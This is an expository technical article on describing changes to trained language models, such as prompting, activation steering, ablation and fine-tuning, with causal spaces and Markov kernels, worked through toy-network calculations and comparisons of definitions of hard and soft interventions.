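# Modelling Soft Interventions on AI Systems with Causal Spaces and Markov Kernels

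## Ways of changing a trained model, and the probability needed to describe them

An intervention is a change that someone makes to a system from outside, either to learn how its parts depend on one another or to get a different result. The simplest kind holds one part at a chosen value. For example, an engineer might wire a heating system's thermometer so that it always reads 20 degrees. A soft intervention lets the part keep responding to its causes but changes how it responds, as when the engineer recalibrates the thermometer so that it reads two degrees too high.

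Researchers make both kinds of change to trained AI models. They rewrite prompts, add numbers to a model's internal state, switch components off and retrain on new data, sometimes all in one study. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) proposes causal spaces, which are one candidate for a common mathematical language for these changes. A causal space is an ordinary probability space plus a family of rules that give the behaviour of the whole system once some part of it has a given value. Little published work applies causal spaces to trained models, so anyone doing this has to work out most of the encoding from the definitions.

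### What a language model computes

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which goes on to the next layer. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. Each layer's computation depends on the weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs.

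After the last layer, the model computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A sampler then draws one token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes this draw as throwing a dart at random at a segment of length 1, divided into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities. The piece the dart hits determines the token. The new token is added to the text, and the model repeats the computation to get the next one. In this idealised picture, everything before the draw is deterministic, so the same prompt and weights always give the same probabilities.

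### Four kinds of change

Prompting changes the input text by adding an instruction, a few worked examples or some earlier turns of dialogue. The new input changes the model's activations but not its weights.

Activation steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs, again with the weights fixed. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common method, which uses the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting groups of examples as the direction to add. The later layers then process the shifted activation as they would any other.

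Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as an attention head. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each component's output by a gate that is normally 1, and ablates a component by setting its gate to 0. Some researchers replace the output with an average instead, because zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

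Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its weights. The change applies to every later prompt, and undoing it means restoring the old weights.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these methods using the image of a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the path's starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way.

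Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, come close to making all four changes to a single model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant. They studied what they call caving, in which a model picks the wrong option suggested by a cue in a multiple-choice prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". On questions where an assistant-trained model caves, putting eight generic turns of dialogue before the question raised the base model's caving rate from 0.22 to 0.69. The same eight texts without the chat roles did not strengthen the cue's effect. On another set of questions, adding one direction to the base model's activations at layer 12 raised caving to 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a model that had gone through full supervised fine-tuning. Adding a random direction did not raise it. Fine-tuning the base model on about 200 assistant examples,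 none containing a cue, also brought caving to the level of the fully fine-tuned model, which had trained on 939,000 examples.

In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching, a method related to ablation. They reset the outputs of eight attention heads to the values those heads have when the prompt contains no cue. This reversed 54% to 73% of the answers that had switched in the lightly tuned models, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. The interventions were not interchangeable, however, because models with similar caving rates can differ considerably in other ways. The steered base model answered only 40% of the uncued questions correctly, while the fully fine-tuned model answered 79% correctly.

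The four also overlap more than their names suggest. A prompt affects the output only through activations, so *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of steering in which the added vector differs from token to token. This gives some reason to hope that a single description could cover all four.

### Events, measures and Markov kernels

A toy network with three parts is enough to introduce the probability. The prompt X is 0 if it contains no cue and 1 if it does. The activation H is a single number, 0, 1 or 2. The output Y is 0 for the correct answer and 1 for the cued wrong one. In normal running H simply copies X, so no prompt ever produces H = 2. The probability of the wrong answer is 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3H:

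| Probability that Y = 1 | H = 0 | H = 1 | H = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| X = 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The numbers are invented. Y depends on X as well as H to imitate real models, where a single activation is seldom the only route from prompt to output. Other heads and positions also carry information about the prompt.

The possible outcomes are the 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 triples (x, h, y). They form a product space, which means that each outcome has one coordinate for each part of the system. An event is a set of outcomes. For example, "the model gives the wrong answer" is the event that contains the six triples with y = 1.

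A sigma-algebra is the collection of events that one can ask about at a given level of detail. It must contain the whole space, the complement of each of its events, and the union of any sequence of them. The largest sigma-algebra here has 2¹² = 4,096 events. A smaller one has four: the impossible event, X = 0, X = 1 and the certain event. These are exactly the events that someone who sees only the prompt can check.

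A probability measure assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. The whole space has probability 1, and the probability that at least one of several non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite sequence of events. Suppose half of all prompts contain the cue. Then only four outcomes have nonzero probability: (0, 0, 0) has 0.45, (0, 0, 1) has 0.05, (1, 1, 0) has 0.20 and (1, 1, 1) has 0.30. The event Y = 1 has probability 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35.

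With twelve outcomes, one could skip the sigma-algebra and list a probability for each triple. But actual activations are vectors of real numbers, and some sets of these vectors are so irregular that no sensible definition of volume works for every set. Mathematicians therefore choose which sets count as events before assigning probabilities to them.

A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each input. K(x, B) is the probability that it gives to event B when the input is x. Park and colleagues, who call it a transition probability kernel, require that K(x, ·) be a probability measure for each fixed x and that K(x, B) be a measurable function of x for each fixed B. Measurable means that for any threshold, such as one half, the set of inputs for which B has probability above that threshold is an event. On finite spaces where every subset is an event, the measurability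 condition always holds, and a kernel is a table whose rows sum to 1. The table above is a kernel with six inputs (x, h), and it omits the column for Y = 0.

Kernels chain together. If K leads from x to y and M leads from y to z, the composite is

(M ∘ K)(x, C) = ∫ M(y, C) K(x, dy),

which in the finite case means: sum over every intermediate y, weighting each by its probability. Ordinary functions fit in as well, as kernels that put probability 1 on a single result. In the toy network the composite from prompt to output gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1 for X = 0 and 0.6 for X = 1. Averaging over the two equally likely prompts returns the 0.35 from before.

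Machine learning also uses the word "kernel" in a second, unrelated sense. A reproducing kernel is a function k(a, b) that takes two points and returns one number, typically larger the more alike the points are; exp(−|a − b|²) is a common choice. Statisticians can average these numbers over samples to judge whether two distributions differ. A Markov kernel takes a point and an event and returns a probability. All the kernels in a causal space are Markov kernels.

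### Text generation as a chain of kernels

One step of text generation is a Markov kernel from the text so far to the next token. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, breaks the step into three:

k_gen = k_head ∘ k_bb ∘ k_emb.

The embedding k_emb turns tokens into vectors, the backbone k_bb runs the layers to produce a final activation, and the head k_head turns that activation into a distribution over the vocabulary. The first two are deterministic, so randomness enters only through the head. This decomposition holds for any model that produces text token by token, whatever its architecture. The setting is a Markov category, an algebra of boxes and wires in which the boxes behave like random processes. In Zhang's main example, each box is a Markov kernel.

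Repeating the step gives a whole answer, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present state. The next token depends on more than the last one, so Aboulalaâ takes the state to be the whole window of text that the model can process at once. Each step drops the oldest token and appends a new one, which makes generation a Markov chain on these windows. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that any autoregressive model with a finite window is equivalent to a Markov chain. The prompt is the chain's starting point. Sampling settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, change the kernel but not the prompt or the weights.

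### Conditioning and intervening

A kernel from prompt to output describes how the model behaves when nobody interferes with its insides. The standard tool for describing interference is the structural causal model. It has one equation per variable, and each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and an independent noise term. The toy network becomes

X := N_X, H := X, Y := 1 if N_Y < 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3H, and 0 otherwise,

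where N_X is a fair coin and N_Y a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sign := marks a direction: H takes its value from X, and never the reverse. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, writes a real language model in the same form. The prompt tokens and one random number per generated token come from outside, and each output token is a fixed function of the text so far and its random number.

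The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses an intervention as an edit to the equations. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) defines do(X = x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x, cutting the arrows into X, and leaving every other equation unchanged. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) credits Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi with a version for kernels, which reads causal diagrams as stochastic matrices (the finite form of Markov kernels) and treats an intervention as an operation on the diagram.

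Intervening differs from conditioning, which leaves the system unchanged and considers only the cases where X happened to equal x. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a very small example in which X and Y both copy a coin flip U. Among the cases with X = 1, Y is always 1. If X is instead forced to 1, Y is still 1 only half the time, because the coin has not changed. Park and colleagues show the same difference over time with Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Conditioning on the path being at 0 at time 1 changes its likely course before that moment. Setting the path to 0 at time 1 does not affect its earlier course. The path jumps to 0 and starts again from there.

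Conditioning and intervening also give different probabilities in the toy network. Among ordinary runs with H = 1, the wrong answer has probability 0.6, since all of them had the cue in the prompt. Under do(H = 1), half the prompts have no cue, and the probability is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5. The prompt is a common cause of the activation and the output, so conditioning mixes its influence with that of H. The conditional probability given H = 2 is undefined because no ordinary run has that activation, but under do(H = 2) the wrong answer has probability 0.8, which we cannot estimate from ordinary runs alone.

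The do-operator in this basic form suits only some of the four changes. Giving the network a particular prompt sets X to a constant, and zero ablation does the same to a component's output. Steering by adding 1 to the activation turns H := X into H := X + 1, so H still varies with the prompt. Fine-tuning can change the equations for H and Y together without fixing any variable's value.

Zhang developed the chain of kernels mainly to analyse training and faster decoding, but it can also represent each change. A new prompt is a new input to k_emb. Steering and ablation require splitting k_bb at some layer and altering what passes between the halves. Fine-tuning replaces the kernels with new ones. But the chain on its own only describes one model running forwards. It doesn't specify which kernels must stay the same when another changes, or what happens when someone makes two changes at once.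 Can one formal object supply those rules and describe all four changes?

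## Causal spaces: definition, axioms and the rule for interventions

Causal spaces handle several changes at once by listing how the whole system behaves for every set of parts that someone might fix, alone or together. Park and colleagues arrived at the idea by treating causality as an extension of probability theory. A probability measure alone doesn't describe what would happen if someone interfered, so they keep the standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, and add that information in the form of Markov kernels.

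### The definition

A causal space has four components, (Ω, F, P, K).

Ω is the set of outcomes. It must be a product, with one coordinate for each member of an index set T, because within a single coordinate forcing one value rules out all the others. F is the product sigma-algebra, the smallest one that contains every event about a single coordinate. Park and colleagues write it as H, but H already denotes the activation here. P is the observational measure, the distribution of the whole system when nobody intervenes.

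K is a family of Markov kernels, called causal kernels, with one kernel K_S for each subset S of T. K_S(ω, A) is the probability of event A when someone sets the coordinates in S to their values in the outcome ω. K_S must be measurable with respect to F_S, the collection of events about S alone, so it depends on ω only through the coordinates in S. Its output is a distribution over the whole system, including the parts upstream of S.

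The kernels must satisfy two axioms:

1. K_∅(ω, A) = P(A) for every outcome ω and every event A.
2. K_S(ω, A ∩ B) = 1_A(ω) K_S(ω, B) for every outcome ω, every A in F_S and every B in F, where 1_A(ω) is 1 if ω belongs to A and 0 otherwise.

Under the first axiom, an intervention on no coordinates changes nothing. The second axiom gives what Park and colleagues call interventional determinism. If B is the whole space, the axiom reduces to K_S(ω, A) = 1_A(ω), so the coordinates in S take their assigned values with certainty. For example, an intervention that sets the temperature to 20 degrees cannot leave it at 18.

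Their first example has two coordinates, the altitude and temperature of a random place. Under P the two are jointly normal, with means of 1,000 metres and 10 degrees, and higher places tend to be colder. Setting the altitude to a metres gives the temperature a normal distribution with mean (1200 − a)/20, the same as its conditional distribution given that altitude. Setting the temperature, say by heating the place, leaves the distribution of altitude unchanged. Under P each coordinate helps to predict the other, and only the kernels specify that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

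Kernels must exist even for interventions that nobody could carry out. Park and colleagues mention the effect of sunlight on the moon's temperature, which one could measure only by covering the sun. The problem is milder for activation values that no prompt produces, such as H = 2 in the earlier toy network, because a researcher can set an activation to any number and run the later layers.

### The toy network and its eight kernels

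The toy network from the previous section needs some changes because its activation took only three values, whereas activations in actual networks are real numbers. The prompt X is now 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The activation is H = 2X − 1, so without intervention it is either 1 or −1. The output Y is 1 with probability sigmoid(H), where sigmoid(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)) turns any real number into a probability. X now affects Y only through H. The network and its kernels are not taken from the literature, but the kernels follow from the definition above.

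The outcome space is {0, 1} × ℝ × {0, 1}. The two values of the sigmoid that matter most are sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.731 and sigmoid(−1) ≈ 0.269, which give

P(Y = 1) = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 ≈ 0.685.

Three coordinates have eight subsets, so the causal space has eight kernels:

| Kernel | X | H | Probability that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_∅ = P | 1 with probability 0.9 | 2X − 1 | 0.685 overall |
| K_X(x, ·) | x | 2x − 1 | sigmoid(2x − 1) |
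| K_H(h, ·) | 1 with probability 0.9 | h | sigmoid(h) |
| K_Y(y, ·) | 1 with probability 0.9 | 2X − 1 | 1 if y = 1, otherwise 0 |
| K_XH((x, h), ·) | x | h | sigmoid(h) |
| K_XY((x, y), ·) | x | 2x − 1 | 1 if y = 1, otherwise 0 |
| K_HY((h, y), ·) | 1 with probability 0.9 | h | 1 if y = 1, otherwise 0 |
| K_XHY((x, h, y), ·) | x | h | 1 if y = 1, otherwise 0 |

K_X describes giving the network a particular prompt. The output is 1 with probability 0.731 for x = 1 and 0.269 for x = 0. K_H describes overwriting the activation. Setting h = 0, which never occurs in ordinary running, makes the output 1 with probability 0.5. K_XH describes doing both at once, and its last column does not depend on x because the prompt affects the output only through the activation.

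Unlike the other kernels, K_Y differs from ordinary conditioning. Forcing the output to be 1 doesn't affect the prompt, so X is still 1 with probability 0.9. But if we observe an output of 1 in an ordinary run, the probability that X is 1 rises to 0.658 / 0.685, or about 0.96.

Conditioning on H and setting H also give different results, but only for the prompt, which comes before H. In ordinary runs with H = 1, the prompt is always 1, whereas setting H to 1 leaves the probability that the prompt is 1 at 0.9. Both give Y = 1 with probability 0.731. Park and colleagues call H a source of Y when conditioning and setting give the same probabilities for Y. The earlier toy network lacked this property because its prompt also affected the output directly.

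### The rule for interventions

Setting coordinates to fixed values is the simplest intervention on a causal space. In general, an intervention consists of an intervention set U (the coordinates to act on), a replacement measure Q (a probability distribution for those coordinates) and an internal mechanism L. The result is a new causal space with a new measure and new kernels.

The new measure is

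P^do(U,Q)(A) = ∫ Q(dω) K_U(ω, A).  (1)

The rule averages the old kernel K_U over values of U drawn from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one value, the result is K_U at that value. Suppose someone overwrites the toy network's activation with 0 or 2, each with probability ½. Since sigmoid(0) = 0.5 and sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.881, the output is 1 with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.881 ≈ 0.690.

The new kernels describe what happens if somebody intervenes again, this time by setting the coordinates in S:

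K_S^do(U,Q,L)(ω, A) = ∫ L_{S∩U}(ω_{S∩U}, dω′_U) K_{S∪U}((ω_{S∖U}, ω′_U), A).  (2)

In this formula, S ∩ U contains the coordinates that belong to both interventions, S ∪ U those that belong to at least one, and S ∖ U those that belong only to the second. ω_{S∩U} is the part of ω that concerns S ∩ U, and likewise for the other subscripts. L is a family of causal kernels on U alone, with one kernel L_V for each subset V of U, and it satisfies the same two axioms with Q in place of P.

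The calculation first applies L_{S∩U}, which takes the values that the second intervention gives to coordinates inside U and returns a distribution over values ω′_U for all of U. It then applies the old kernel K_{S∪U}, which takes ω′_U and the values that the second intervention gives to coordinates outside U, and returns the distribution of the whole system.

Three special cases illustrate the rule. If S is empty, L_∅ is Q and equation 2 reduces to equation 1. If S contains all of U, the new kernel equals the old K_S, so a later intervention on the same coordinates overwrites the earlier one. If S and U are disjoint, the coordinates in U are still drawn from Q, whatever values the coordinates in S are set to. For instance, after the random overwriting of H described above, the prompt no longer influences the output. Setting the prompt to 1 leaves the output at 0.690, whereas in the untouched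 network it would give 0.731. A steered activation still responds to the prompt, so an encoding of steering has to include X in U as well.

L matters only when U has at least two coordinates. Take U = {X, H} and let Q give the pairs (1, 1) and (0, −1) probability one half each. By equation 1 the output is 1 with probability 0.5. There is still a choice to make about L:

- L could keep the link from X to H, so that L_X(x, ·) puts H at 2x − 1. This is the original network with a different mix of prompts. Setting the prompt to 1 afterwards gives Y = 1 with probability 0.731.
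- L could contain no link, so that H stays at 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever anyone does to X. Setting the prompt to 1 afterwards gives Y = 1 with probability 0.5.

No number of samples could distinguish these two systems before the second intervention. Q determines the distribution observed after an intervention, and L determines how the parts that were intervened on respond to one another under the next intervention.

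Park and colleagues prove that the result of any such intervention also satisfies the two axioms. One can therefore chain interventions within the framework, as a study must when it steers a model and then ablates part of it. Park and colleagues also state in a footnote that arbitrary choices of Q and L would give any soft intervention.

Not every later paper keeps L. Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, restate the rule in full. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, choose only U and Q, and so does *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026). Park and Zhou's formula for the new kernels is

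K_S^do(U,Q)(ω, A) = ∫ Q(dω′_{U∖S}) K_{S∪U}((ω_S, ω′_{U∖S}), A),

which is equation 2 with no causal links inside U. Applied to the pair (X, H) above, it always yields the second system and never the first. Anyone who wants to model soft interventions should therefore start from the 2023 rule.

### From structural equations to a causal space

Nobody has to write the kernels by hand if a structural causal model is available. Park and colleagues give a construction that turns any such model, provided it has no cycles and its noise terms are independent, into exactly one causal space:

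1. Choose a set S and the values for its coordinates.
2. Use the do-operator to put these constants in place of the equations for S.
3. Draw the noise terms from their usual distribution and compute the variables in order, causes first.
4. The distribution of the result is K_S at those values.

With S empty this gives the observational measure, as the first axiom requires, and the constants in step 2 take care of the second. The toy network's equations are

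X := 1 if N_X < 0.9, and 0 otherwise; H := 2X − 1; Y := 1 if N_Y < sigmoid(H), and 0 otherwise,

where N_X and N_Y are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. To get K_H(0, ·), replace the middle equation with H := 0. The prompt still comes from N_X and is 1 with probability 0.9, and the output is 1 whenever N_Y is below 0.5. The other seven rows of the table come from the same three equations in the same way.

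Buchholz and colleagues also build small causal spaces like this. In one, X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables and Y is their sum plus noise. Setting Y leaves X₁ and X₂ independent, but conditioning on Y makes them dependent, because for a given Y a large X₁ tends to go with a small X₂.

A similar construction works for potential outcomes, the framework most common in economics and medicine. That framework has a separate outcome variable Y_z for each possible treatment z, and the construction defines K_Z(z, B) as the probability that Y_z falls in B.

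The construction keeps the distribution after each intervention but discards which noise value led to which outcome, so the resulting space cannot be used to answer counterfactual questions about a single run. *Counterfactual Spaces* addresses this gap.

### What causal spaces add

The construction does not work in reverse, because some causal spaces do not correspond to any structural causal model on the same variables. Park and colleagues give three kinds of example.

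One is correlation without a modelled common cause. Monthly ice cream sales and shark attacks in the United States rise and fall together, though neither causes the other. A basic structural model with only these two variables can't represent this, because without an arrow between them, independent noise makes them independent. The modeller has to add temperature, then perhaps the state of the economy, and wherever the list stops, has to assume that no further common cause exists. A causal space needs only the two variables. P is a distribution in which they are strongly correlated, and the kernel for intervening on either one leaves the other's distribution unchanged.

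Causal spaces can also represent cycles. For example, the amount of rice on the market affects its price, and the price affects how much farmers grow. Structural equations that refer to each other in this way may have no solution, as with A := B + 1 and B := A, or they may have several. In a causal space, one specifies the two responses separately, so no equations have to be solvable. In Park and colleagues' example, holding the supply at 3 million tonnes gives an average price of 4,500 won per kilogram, and holding the price at 6,000 won gives an average supply of 4 million tonnes.

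The last is continuous time, as in Brownian motion. Structural equations need direct causes, but no earlier moment is the direct cause of a later one, because there is always another moment between them. The kernels still apply because they don't use direct causes.

For a trained model, the treatment of common causes is more useful than the treatment of cycles and continuous time, because a network's layers and its successive tokens both form chains of separate steps without cycles. Two attention heads in the same layer read the same prompt, so their outputs are correlated although neither affects the other. A researcher could describe the two outputs alone, without modelling where prompts come from.

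### Nothing ties the kernels together

The kernels of a causal space are primitive, meaning that whoever builds the space specifies each one, and in general none can be derived from the others. Park and colleagues consider this an advantage. Someone who intervenes on one part of a system wants to know the effect on the whole. K_S describes this effect, whereas a structural equation describes how everything else affects one part. Taking the distributions as given also guarantees that they exist, while cyclic structural equations don't guarantee this.

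The drawback of causal spaces is that they need a kernel for every subset of coordinates, so a system with n coordinates needs 2ⁿ kernels. That is eight for the toy network and over a million for 20 coordinates. For a model with 1,000 attention heads, treating each head's output as one coordinate, the number has 302 digits. The axioms in *Axiomatization of interventional probability distributions* (Sadeghi and Soo, 2025) require less. They also avoid the assumptions of a structural model and cover most cases with hidden variables and cycles, even though the theory relies only on interventions on single variables.

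The two axioms allow almost any combination of kernels, so a few kernels do not generally determine the others. For example, we can replace the toy network's K_XH with a kernel that gives Y = 1 with probability 0.99 for all values of x and h, leave every other kernel unchanged, and both axioms still hold. Setting only the activation to 0 then gives an output of 1 half the time, but setting the activation to 0 and the prompt to either 0 or 1 gives it 99% of the time. Since every prompt is either 0 or 1, the first figure should also be 99%. The toy network's equations exclude such a case because they force K_H to be the average of K_XH over the prompts.

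Park and colleagues concede a version of this point. They discuss a property called composition, under which intervening on S has the same result as intervening on S and R together, if R is given the distribution that intervening on S alone would give it. Composition can fail in a causal space, and some failures are reasonable. For example, if someone redraws the toy network's activation H from its usual distribution, 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, H keeps that distribution but no longer depends on the prompt. However, the axioms also permit absurd failures.

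A structural model avoids them through modularity, the assumption that one can change a single mechanism and leave the others as they were. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) writes it as a formula. If someone replaces the mechanism of variable i, the new joint distribution is

p̃(x_i | its new parents) × ∏_{j≠i} p(x_j | parents of x_j),

where the parents of a variable are its direct causes, and every factor except the one for i is the same as before. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions, depends on this assumption. Causal spaces have only a partial substitute. Equation 2 reuses the old kernel K_{S∪U}, so the response of everything outside U to given values inside U survives the intervention. But the definition contains no such thing as "the mechanism of H", which means that one cannot even state the assumption that a change to H's mechanism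 leaves Y's alone. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which uses causal spaces in machine learning, adds both missing pieces to the definition: a causal graph and one mechanism per variable.

The objection is stronger for a neural network. In practice, one would get K_H by writing a value into the activation, running the rest of the network many times and counting the outputs. The program that does this is already a structural causal model, of the form that Simmons gave for language models. Park and Zhou take a similar approach in their own language-model example. They freeze the weights, take the kernel from prompts to output texts directly from the model, and average over a distribution of prompts to get the observational measure. Their example has no coordinates for activations. It is fair to ask what the extra definitions contribute when every number comes from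 the network.

Park and colleagues expect structural models and potential outcomes to be much more useful than causal spaces in the vast majority of situations that suit those frameworks. They write that causal spaces "cannot compete in terms of interpretability". They also think the assumptions needed to infer causal effects from observational data are easier to express in the older frameworks, which they do not claim causal spaces should replace. They compare their work to measure-theoretic probability, which is valuable even though applied statisticians rarely use it.

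*Causal Spaces*, a later talk by Park, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), describes structural models and potential outcomes as "valuable tools to specify a causal space". Using structural models this way seems sensible for trained models. The network's equations generate the kernels, which rules out the absurd combinations, and a researcher can compute each kernel when it is needed instead of storing 2ⁿ tables. The causal space is then worth adding only if Q and L let a researcher describe changes that the basic do-operator cannot.

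## What counts as a soft intervention

Whether Q and L can describe such changes depends on which changes are meant. Researchers use "soft intervention" for several different operations and draw the line between hard and soft in different places.

### Four changes to one activation

In the toy network from the previous section, the prompt X is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the activation is H = 2X − 1, and the output Y is 1 with probability sigmoid(H). Someone who wants to interfere with H has at least four options:

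- Set H to a value, such as 0.
- Draw H from a fixed distribution whatever the prompt is, for example 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1.
- Replace the mechanism of H with another function of the prompt, such as H := 2X + 1.
- Transform the mechanism of H, for example by adding 2 to whatever the old mechanism returns.

The table gives the probability that Y = 1 after each change. The figures are calculations for the toy network and do not come from the literature.

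| Change to H | Usual mix of prompts | X then set to 0 | X then set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.685 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Set to 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Draw from the fixed distribution | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Replace with 2X + 1 | 0.930 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Add 2 to the old mechanism | 0.930 | 0.731 | 0.953 |

Setting H to a fixed value and drawing it at random both cut it off from the prompt, so the prompt no longer affects the output. With the usual mix of prompts, the random draw does not change how often Y = 1, so its effect on the output appears only when comparing different prompts.

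Replacing and transforming give the same numbers here, but they are different operations. Suppose fine-tuning changes the mechanism of H to 3X − 1. Replacing it with 2X + 1 erases that change, and Y = 1 again has probability 0.930. Adding 2 to it instead gives H := 3X + 1 and a probability of 0.957. The operations also differ when applied twice to the original mechanism. A second replacement with 2X + 1 changes nothing, while a second addition of 2 gives H := 2X + 3 and raises the probability to 0.989.

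### Replacing a mechanism

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish structural from parametric interventions. A structural intervention makes a variable independent of its former causes, either by setting its value or by drawing it from a fixed distribution. A parametric intervention changes how a variable's distribution depends on its causes without removing the dependence. Many later researchers call these hard and soft interventions, respectively.

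Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, treat these changes as cases of one operation. They write σ_X for what someone does to the variable X. One can leave X alone, fix it, compute it from other variables with a chosen function, or draw it from a new conditional distribution P*(x | z), where z stands for the values of some other variables. The joint distribution becomes

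P*(x | z) × ∏ P(v | parents of v),

where the product runs over every variable except X. If P* puts all its weight on one value, this is the ordinary do-operator, and if z is empty, it is a draw from a fixed distribution. The variables in z need not be former causes of X, as long as the new dependence creates no cycle.

Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, use a narrower definition. They start from a structural causal model in which each variable X has an equation F_X(x, e), where x stands for the other variables and e for the noise. A soft intervention on a set V of variables replaces F_X with a new function f_X for each X in V, and leaves the other equations and the noise distribution unchanged. A hard intervention is the special case in which each f_X is constant. They mention increasing the weights of a neural network as an example of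 a change that is not a hard intervention, since it alters mechanisms without fixing any value.

Massidda and colleagues add two restrictions. The new function must take the same kinds of input and output as the old one, and it may depend only on variables that the old one depended on. In the toy network, making Y depend on H + X instead of H is not a soft intervention in their sense, because the old equation for Y did not involve the prompt X. Drawing H at random is not one either, because the draw would need a noise term and the equation for H has none. The random draw is also not a hard intervention in their sense, because it does not set H to a constant.

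### Transforming a mechanism

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define three nested kinds of change. Their aim is a common mathematical language for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, and a soft intervention replaces it with any function of the variables in the model. The third kind, which they call an interventional, takes the old mechanisms of the targeted variables as input and returns new ones. They write the new mechanism of X as

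I_X⟨F_X⟩.

For the steered toy network, the interventional is I_H⟨F_H⟩ = F_H + 2. A soft intervention is an interventional that returns the same mechanism whatever the old one was. A hard intervention is, in turn, a soft intervention whose mechanism returns the same value for all inputs.

This definition of "soft" is broader than the one from 2023, because the new function may depend on variables that had no influence before. But the framework is narrower in that Geiger and colleagues work with deterministic models, since they are interested in the computations inside neural networks. Their theory therefore does not include random draws or distributions over prompts, so one has to add the probabilities separately to get the figure of 0.930 for the steered toy network.

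Geiger and colleagues introduced interventionals because interpretability researchers often want to change a feature that is spread over many neurons, each of which also contributes to other features. Replacing the whole mechanism of every neuron involved would change those other features too. An interventional can alter one part of what the neurons compute and keep the rest. But the definition places almost no limits on how the new mechanism relates to the old one, so Geiger and colleagues single out classes of interventionals, called intervention algebras, that behave in an orderly way when combined.

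### Interventions as switches

In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2021), the statistician Philip Dawid represents interventions by adding a variable F, called a regime indicator, to the model. When F is set to "idle", nobody intervenes. Every other setting stands for a particular intervention. Whoever uses the model chooses the setting, so F has no probability distribution of its own. P(y | F = f) is the distribution of the output y under regime f.

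For the toy network, F could have two settings, with H := 2X − 1 under "idle" and H := 2X + 1 under "steer". Each setting can select any mechanism, so this scheme can represent soft interventions as easily as hard ones.

Regime indicators also let us state causal assumptions as conditional independences. For instance, the assumption that steering changes only the mechanism of H becomes the statement that Y is independent of F given H. We can check this in the toy network at H = 1, which occurs in both regimes. An idle run has H = 1 when the prompt is 1, and a steered run has H = 1 when the prompt is 0. In both cases Y = 1 has probability 0.731, as the assumption requires.

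The condition has to include every direct cause of the output. In the first toy network, the prompt X also affected Y directly, and Y = 1 had probability 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3H, with H := X. Steering that network by adding 1 gives H = 1 when X = 0, so the probability is 0.4. An idle run with H = 1 has X = 1, so the probability is 0.6. These probabilities differ because the prompts differ, even though the mechanism of Y is the same. Given both X and H, the output is again independent of F.

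Causal spaces lack separate mechanisms, but adding F as an extra coordinate partly makes up for this. The modeller can then require that, once X and H are set, Y has the same distribution for every value of F. But the modeller has to list the regimes in advance, and a steering vector of adjustable strength needs a separate value of F for each strength.

### "Hard" and "soft" in causal spaces

Park and colleagues use "hard" and "soft" in two ways. In the footnote that allows any Q and L for a soft intervention, they call an intervention hard if Q puts all its weight on a single outcome. In their appendix, an intervention with any Q is hard if L is trivial, meaning that L contains no causal links within U.

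The two criteria disagree in both directions, as four interventions on the toy network show:

| Intervention | Footnote: Q has a single outcome | Appendix: L is trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Set H to 0 | Hard | Hard |
| Draw H from a fixed distribution | Not hard | Hard |
| Put X and H at 1, keeping the link from X to H | Hard | Not hard |
| Change the mix of prompts, keeping the link from X to H | Not hard | Not hard |

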